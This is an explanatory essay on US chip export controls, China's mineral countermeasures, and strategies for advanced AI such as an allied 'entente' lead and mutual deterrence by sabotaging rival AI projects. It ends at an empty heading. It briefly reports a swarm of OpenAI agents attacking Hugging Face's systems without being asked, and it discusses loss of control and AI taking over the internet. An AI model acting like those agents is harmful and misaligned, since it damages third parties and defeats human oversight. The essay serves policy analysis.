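# A technologically divided or a cooperatively shared future with advanced AI

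## What can be divided or shared, and how AI chips came to be restricted

On 16 November 2026, the United States Department of Commerce issued a rule intended to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries' data centres. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office within Commerce that licenses exports. It took effect on 19 November, the same day President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen for their third summit of the year, which was notably warm. According to the Chinese account of the talks, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, both governments pledged greater cooperation on artificial intelligence.

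Both events bear on a dispute about who should have this technology. Some people argue that, to keep the world safe, a group of allied states must control the most advanced AI and deny rivals the means to build it. Others think a world split this way would be bleak and unstable, and that rivals have to share the technology, or at least work together to control its dangers.

Advanced AI means systems able to do most intellectual work at or above expert level, and the successors to those systems. Developers train and run them with compute, the processing power that comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A bloc is a group of states that share technology among themselves and restrict what outsiders can get. A lead is the time, measured in months, by which one developer or country is ahead of the next. Much of the dispute is about how a lead affects the risk of loss of control, in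 which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Advocates of a bloc hope that a lead would allow time to prevent this, while their critics expect the race for a lead to use up that time.

Under a 2026 executive order, US federal texts use "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "AI", so an "SI chip" in a Commerce Department document is an ordinary AI chip. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

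"Divided" and "shared" are the ends of a range, because a state can withhold some AI technologies and share others. It can refuse to sell the machines that make chips, or sell those machines but not the chips. It can also refuse to sell either and still let foreigners use chips remotely by renting data centre capacity from a cloud company. Model weights can be shared or withheld separately. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the model works, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run or alter the model. Some developers keep their weights as trade secrets, while others publish them and so release what is called an open-weight model.

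The remaining items have little to do with hardware. A country can share knowledge about safety with a rival, such as a method of testing whether a model deceives its supervisors, without sharing the model itself. A leading country can pass on part of the income from AI, through payments or cheap access, while keeping all the development at home. It can also give others a say in which systems to build, how fast, and when to stop. A country might receive a generous share of the income without a vote on these decisions, or the reverse. A proposal to share or withhold AI is therefore vague unless it specifies which item it covers.

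### The supply chain

Governments have concentrated on compute because of how the industry makes AI chips. A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, layer after layer, and other machines deposit, etch and inspect material between exposures. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. American and Japanese firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, supply much of the other equipment.

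The next step is fabrication, and very few companies can run these machines well enough to mass-produce the most advanced processors. The most important is TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. It makes the H200, a processor for training and running advanced models that features prominently in the history below, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States are the nearest alternatives.

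A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, is also specialised, and TSMC does much of it.

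Most companies that sell AI chips own no factories. Nvidia and AMD, both American, use specialised software, much of it also American, to design processors, and pay other companies to manufacture them. Data centre operators then install thousands of these chips, supply power and cooling, and link them with networks fast enough for many chips to work on one model. Data centres can operate almost anywhere with enough electricity and can serve customers on other continents.

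At the stages before the data centre, a buyer depends on a handful of firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If certain of these firms refuse to sell, no other supplier offers a comparable product in comparable quantity. The United States can sometimes restrict sales without the other governments' cooperation, because its export law covers some foreign-made goods. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can fall under US jurisdiction if it was made with American technology, software or equipment, and the leading factories all use American equipment. China has companies at several of these stages, including Huawei, which designs AI chips. How quickly they are closing the gap is one of the central factual questions in the dispute.

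### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, equipment for making them, and computers containing them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The chip control applied only to chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that kept most of the processing power but exchanged data more slowly.

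In October 2023 Commerce dropped the test of data exchange. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the revision was meant to close loopholes and limit China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end chips. The main measure became total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

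The same revision required licences for chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, a wording that was later disputed. A further package in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory to the list. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* gives the package's aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

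Policy then changed direction several times in a year. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for chips worldwide, and controlled the export of certain model weights. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government also reversed itself on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China now required a licence, and in July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant the licences. In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a considerably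 stronger chip.

Commerce put that decision into law on 15 January 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse an application to sell such chips to China. They would now judge each case separately, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions were detailed:

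- shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number that the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the sales may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export;
- the buyer must screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties do not gain remote access.

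The government also charged a 25% tariff on eligible chips that passed through the United States on their way to China. It never approved sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies under this licence, but this time much of the resistance came from Beijing. China wanted its technology firms to buy domestic processors, and it let in the first limited deliveries only in August 2026, under case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters figures cited in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia reported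 $2.4 billion of sales to China from the chip family that includes the H200 in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said that it was no longer shipping these products to China, and gave no reason.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

These rules governed where chips could go. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared to be free to rent time on them in a data centre in a neighbouring country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

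The November rule addresses rental first. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or "Country Group D:5". That group is the states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which matches the H200 figure given above (12 million divided by 15,800 is about 760). The threshold is low, since leading developers train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

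Several provisions make the licence requirement harder to evade. Sites that operate as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large contract among small buildings. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain one, until about 17 February 2027. The exporter must also ask about the data centre's customers, and if the operator will not answer, Commerce presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the requirement covers a customer from another country if that customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Officials will review applications case by case, so the requirement is not a ban. The one outright exemption is for compute that serves only commercial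 recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the customer is Chinese, because Commerce sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from there to forbidden buyers. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their sales meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to a data centre in Malaysia, subject to the limit on Chinese customers, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters already needed licences for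 roughly 40 countries before November. The Emirates were probably among them, which would explain why Commerce's summary names only the other five.

Commerce also narrowed the ways chip designers in certain countries can have advanced processors made at foreign factories, and it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which ended the control on model weights. The United States thus tightened its rules on remote access to chips on the same day it dropped a restriction on weights that it had never enforced.

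The part of the rule most likely to end in court is Commerce's claim, in the preamble, that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" had always covered chips that a Chinese company did not own but mainly used remotely. Commerce advises companies that read the phrase more narrowly to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the department's assertions on this point contestable. Beijing objected to the rule as a whole. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" on 17 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the Chinese Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

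### China's controls on minerals

China's strongest countermeasure so far has been to restrict exports of raw materials, whose supply it dominates much as the American side dominates chips. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to a US Geological Survey estimate cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, China retaliated against American chip controls by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it put controls on seven rare earth elements, and that October it broadened those controls. After a trade truce, it suspended the ban and the October measures in November 2025, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027. But Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports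 that general licensing requirements and a prohibition on sales to the US military remain in force.

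## The case for a lead held by one bloc

American officials have defended the chip controls mainly by pointing to what China's military could do with advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes the broader argument that the whole world would be safer if one group of states stayed ahead. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. In a section on peace and governance, he proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, even a temporary one, and then offer the benefits of AI to other countries on conditions.

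### The entente strategy

The strategy starts from the claim that powerful AI could give the country that controls it a large military advantage. By "powerful AI" Amodei means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government could assign these copies to weapons research, drone production and intelligence at the same time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei compared a country without such AI, or three years behind in it, to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The leader might also keep extending its advantage, because each generation of AI can help to design the next. Researchers use the term "decisive strategic advantage"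 for a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a lead in AI would turn into power of this kind. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and logistics would stop mattering. These questions are fair, because the comparison with the Marines assumes a gap of three years, and a country a few months ahead would still have to build the drones.

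Nuclear weapons raise a similar doubt, since a country facing conquest could threaten to retaliate with them. Amodei answers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that powerful AI might find ways to detect nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that watch for launches. He adds that a government might subdue other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without any moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He does not claim to know that any of this is feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on its being impossible.

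Supporters of the strategy also need to explain why one holder of this power would be better than another. In 2024 Amodei wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace as he expected it to favour health, since both sides in a conflict can use it. He was more pessimistic in his 2026 essay, arguing that autocrats today depend on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, and that autonomous drones would remove this check. A model that could read all of a country's communications could also list everyone who disagrees with the government. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he worries about, because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already uses AI-based surveillance, including against the Uyghur minority.

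He does not think a balance between equals would solve the problem. If several powers had such AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He also doubts that the balance would hold. He said on a podcast in February 2026 that two equally strong AI powers would be less stable than two nuclear powers, because each might believe it could win (The News International, *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*).

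The coalition would expand its own AI quickly and hold its rivals back by blocking or delaying their access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It could do this without attacking anyone, because most of the key firms in the supply chain are in the United States and countries friendly to it.

The rest of the plan is a bargain, backed by the coalition's military superiority. The coalition would share AI's benefits with a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support, including support for its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei's model was Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civil nuclear technology in return for a promise not to use it for weapons. The coalition's worst adversaries would be isolated, and eventually they would do better to accept the same terms and give up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the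 year the Soviet Union collapsed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied within days that the race itself would end in loss of control over AI, whoever was ahead.

### How the strategy changed between 2024 and 2026

"The Adolescence of Technology" appeared as Washington was opening the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200. In it, Amodei advised against selling China chips, chipmaking tools or data centres, and called this perhaps the most important single step. He argues that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and expects powerful AI to arrive within those years, so sales now would help China when help matters most. That month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO says selling advanced AI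 chips to China is ‘crazy’*.

In the same essay, Amodei advises democracies to arm themselves with AI because he sees no other way to respond to autocracies that have it. Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies. He thinks democracies should use it for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their adversaries. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under close scrutiny, because both have legitimate uses in defence. With autonomous weapons, he mainly fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without needing anyone else to obey them.

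Amodei had little hope at this stage for agreements with adversaries and described himself as sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. He made an exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships do not want terrorists to have them. He did want an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, such as mass surveillance with powerful models.

By June 2026 Amodei had worked out the coalition in some detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety tests, help defend each other against AI-enabled attack, and coordinate the approval of new medicines so that patients received them sooner. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Amodei would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met the standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Each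 member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes him as presenting AI as a strategic weapon in the hands of states.

Three months later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

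He proposes three steps:

- Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees, so that they can check what it does. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

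The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei accepts that any real global slowdown will eventually need China's agreement. He does not want American companies to slow down while Chinese ones carry on, and he argues that if the United States widened its lead over the next three to five years, the two sides would have more room to negotiate. They could begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release, and later agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. He thinks a complete global pause is unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

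The purpose of the lead has changed. In 2024, Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly and use its superiority to win countries over. In 2026, he also wants the lead to give developers time to slow down, and his plan now includes an agreement with China, a prospect he had largely written off in January. He has not softened his view of chip controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) restates the global step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable. The controls matter more to the new plan than to the old one, because a coalition that slows down loses some of its lead, and unless China slows too, only restrictions on chips and on the copying of models can make up the loss.

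However, Amodei fears a disaster within 6 to 12 months but expects the best conditions for a deal with China only in three to five years. He says the steps need not come in order, and narrow agreements could come early. Even so, he has to rely mainly on the democracies' own companies during the most dangerous period.

### A lead as time for safety

The idea that a lead provides safety is older than Amodei's slowdown. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it central to "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his book-length essay "Situational Awareness" (June 2024). He too starts from military power. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he writes, in a passage that *Against Racing to AGI* quotes as a good statement of the case for racing. He draws his main comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons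 a few decades more modern than Iraq's destroyed thousands of tanks and lost very few. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of research into that time.

The argument about safety also depends on rapid AI progress. Aschenbrenner expects that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, progress that would have taken many years will take one year or less. Developers will then have very little time to ensure the safety of systems far more capable than any they have studied. A developer can stop to investigate a worrying result only if it has a comfortable lead over its rivals.

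Suppose the leader needs six months for extra safety work. If it is 24 months ahead, it will still be 18 months ahead afterward, but if it is only two months ahead, it will end up four months behind a rival that skipped the work. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to keep what he calls a healthy lead and be ready to use part of it for safety work. He also wants AI companies to guard their research far more closely, since a rival could catch up immediately by stealing a finished model. Once the United States is clearly ahead, he would have it offer China a bargain much like Amodei's, with peaceful benefits in return for limits.

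Amodei gives another reason to use the time late. He thinks a pause in 2023, when the idea first became popular, would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and so could not show the faults researchers most need to study. Current models can do both. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

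However, a lead only gives the leader a chance to slow down, and the leader still has to recognise the danger in time and be willing to do so. A country can also have a long lead when none of its companies does. If two American companies are a few weeks apart, neither has the comfortable margin that Aschenbrenner describes, even if both are a year ahead of every company in China. For this reason, Amodei wants companies in democracies to agree on limits among themselves, and the safety argument is weak without that agreement.

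Modest safety rules would shrink a lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimated tenfold American advantage in compute and concludes that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by 1 or 2%. The 1 or 2% figure excludes a unilateral pause, which few of those advocates want.

### The US government's version

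The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead, but it mostly does not treat a lead as a way to reach negotiated limits. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It proposes to remove regulations that slow developers down, speed up data centre construction, and export complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It also calls for stricter enforcement of the export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Under the plan, agencies would test leading models for national security risks and fund research into how models work, but it contains no proposal to limit AI development by agreement with a rival.

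President Trump put this more bluntly after Amodei called for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also called the demands for government action to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Amodei cites the same danger as his reason for keeping the chip controls while companies slow down, whereas Trump cites it as a reason not to slow down at all.

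In practice the government has been less consistent than this. In the same month it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds, and the White House signed an accord with leading AI companies that, by his account, recommends steps similar to his own on outside evaluators. A government can pursue a lead and still prepare for limits that it might want later, and some supporters of American leadership want this one to go further. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to make sure that companies can build data centres in America, but it also wants the government to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them.

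### Whether to sell China chips

Among people who agree that America should lead, some want to deny China advanced chips, while others want to sell it some so that it keeps depending on American technology. Both views have shaped American policy, which now permits sales of the H200 to China but not of the more powerful Blackwell chips.

The case for denying China advanced chips is that compute is its one serious shortage. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told a Senate committee that AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", in particular on making enough AI chips. Amodei argued in a public letter in July 2026 that China cannot build better models than the United States without American chips. He based this on the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more compute. *Anthropic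 propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the letter, adds that Chinese companies can build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Amodei accepts that distillation partly defeats the chip ban, so he wants a crackdown on companies that do it on an industrial scale.

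The argument for selling American chips to China is about the longer run. According to The Business Times, Nvidia holds that China will develop its own alternatives if the ban stays in place. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America should sell Chinese developers enough for them to become "addicted" to its technology, while keeping its best chips for itself. This is plausible because developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and the more they have written, the harder it is to switch. Sales to Chinese companies also fund Nvidia's next designs. Without those sales, the money goes to Huawei, which gets a large home market without its strongest competitor and may later sell to the rest of the world. And if China depends on American chips, Washington can withhold them in a crisis.

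Amodei dismisses the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. China's behaviour is a stronger objection. The argument requires China to accept dependence, but its government spent most of 2026 keeping the H200 out so that its companies would buy domestic processors. It had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls. Selling chips is therefore unlikely to make China give up its own industry, though it might slow that industry's growth by taking some of its customers.

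Much of the disagreement depends on when advanced AI will arrive. If it is only a year or two away, as Amodei thinks it may well be, extra compute for China now could be decisive, and how Huawei is doing in 2035 hardly matters. If it is fifteen years away, a ban gives up revenue and influence for an advantage that may disappear before it is needed. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia profits from sales to China. Anthropic sells no chips, and it competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in remarks reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

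### Terms from strength, or no binding terms

Supporters of the entente want to secure the lead first and then reach agreement with rivals on the leader's terms. Anthropic makes this order explicit in two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and kept its advantage in compute. In the other, it has not, and China has caught up. Anthropic thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed in the first. There is some logic to this, because a country that cannot win a race has more to gain from rules that slow the race, and a country well ahead can slow down at less risk.

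A lead can also weaken the incentives to agree. A country well ahead has less need of an agreement, and the one behind may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it there. Beijing received Amodei's essay with that suspicion in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan reports, and the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by KPBS, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Governments may accept in private what they criticize in public, so these reactions do not prove that China would refuse a deal, but they suggest that the offer of 2024, in which rivals give up competing in return for benefits, would find little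 support in Beijing.

Some people who favour pressure have already drawn that conclusion. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, holds that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He would have the United States threaten to throttle trade to obtain an agreement on mutual limits. The restrictions would then be most useful for bargaining, and Washington would have to be ready to relax them if China agreed to limits. Amodei's promise to maintain export controls leaves little room for that, at least in the early stages.

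Under the government's version, China would commit to less and receive less in return. The two countries can report incidents to each other and hold talks, but neither accepts a binding limit on what it builds. This is easier to arrange because nobody has to verify anything, and it may help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would not slow a race. If advanced AI turns out to be as hard to control as Amodei fears, everyone's safety depends on what each country chooses to do alone.

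The entente has a similar gap as long as its rivals stay outside. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* accepts Amodei's account of the risks but argues that governance on that scale "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". A dangerous system built outside the coalition would threaten its members too. Amodei would presumably reply that chip controls make such a system less likely and that global coordination is part of his plan. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on how well the controls work and the second on China's consent.

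### Whether the leader would abuse its power

All of these proposals assume that the leading democracy would use its power better than China would, which critics doubt. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Communist Party's AI, and a critic in the American magazine Current Affairs finds it strange that he treats this as a reason for his company to help the US government develop new weapons. Repression in China is a reason to worry about China, but it does not show that Americans, or anyone else, would be safe from a United States that no other country could match.

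Anthropic's own dealings with Washington lend the objection some support. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either but objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do within the law. They threatened to end the relationship. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to foreign sabotage. The company went to court.

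The officials had a point about who should decide, since voters elect governments, not Anthropic. But the episode is awkward for Amodei's strategy. The two disputed uses were close to those he had singled out in January for a ban or strict control. His company was already arming a democracy, as he recommends, but could not get its government to accept his limits even in a contract.

In a second dispute, in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that the order came in a private letter and that one of the models, Claude Fable 5, went offline three days after its release. A fault in the model's safeguards appears to have prompted the order, so the government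 may have had good reason to act. But the order also covered the citizens of every allied democracy. Countries that Amodei wants to draw into a coalition by promising shared technology could see that an American official was able to withdraw it in an afternoon.

The company that proposes the strategy deserves the same suspicion as the government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that competition between AI companies is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the possible abusers of AI and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it.

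He answers the objection by accepting the danger and arguing that the alternative is worse. If democracies do without powerful AI, he says, nothing will be able to resist autocracies that have it. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which the body needs even though it can turn on the body. To reduce that risk, he proposes laws for the United States. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would oversee autonomous weapons, and the government could not use them inside the country. Agencies could no longer buy Americans' personal data in bulk from private companies. Anyone facing legal action by the government would have access to AI as capable as the government's. Other members of the coalition would need similar safeguards.

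The comparison with China is sound but limited. An American company can sue its government and go on criticising it, and a Chinese company in a similar dispute would have far less protection. But the American government already has the models, while the protections Amodei describes were still proposals in June 2026, and most of them need Congress to restrain an executive branch that has resisted such limits. The coalition could not easily make up for the missing protections. It could refuse entry to a small country that used AI for repression, but it could hardly expel the United States, which designs most of the chips. The other members' best leverage over Washington would be their part of the supply chain, the Dutch lithography machines and the Taiwanese factories on which the American lead also depends.

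## The case for rival blocs that deter each other

Others would rely on the leading country's rivals to restrain it, more than on its allies or its own laws. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would stand by while another gained total superiority through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could keep all of them from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers.

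They share Amodei's belief that a lead in AI could be decisive, even against a nuclear power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics written six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that Russia would not feel safe just because Washington promised to use such power peacefully. America's allies would also have reason to worry, since a developer that lost control of its AI would endanger them. A bid for monopoly would therefore provoke an attack before it succeeded, so Hendrycks and his co-authors opposed the American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that some people in Washington wanted.

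### The three parts of the strategy

The first part is a form of deterrence that the authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. The authors think the AI powers are already in this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They want governments to recognise this and manage it.

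They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI research and development runs entirely without people. It could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one. They also consider it a likely route to loss of control, because people would have little oversight of it.

The second part, nonproliferation, aims to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from using AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Governments would track AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear bombs, companies would guard their model weights against theft, and developers would build safeguards into the models they release. Under the third part, competitiveness, a government would secure a domestic supply of AI chips that a war over Taiwan could not cut off, and would bring AI into its economy and armed forces. States can compete hard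 under this strategy as long as none of them tries for a monopoly.

These aims conflict in places. Protecting a company's models from terrorists also makes them harder for foreign intelligence agencies to reach, and deterrence depends on those agencies getting in. Competitiveness also has a limit, because the strategy can tolerate an American lead only if other nuclear powers still think they can do something about it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

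### From espionage to open attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. A state would begin with espionage to learn what its rival is building and where. It could then try covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to make a model train badly while hiding the cause. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power and cooling systems. The next step is physical strikes on the data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to back down.

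Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to stay stable without some work. They set several conditions:

- each side knows the ladder and knows that the other is ready to climb it, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war;
- states develop cyberattacks good enough that they do not need to bomb anything;
- companies build large data centres far from cities;
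- governments can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, if possible with the help of inspections;
- AI chips stay away from regimes and groups that might not respond rationally to a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state should avoid hardening its AI projects so heavily that rivals see this as a drastic escalation.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

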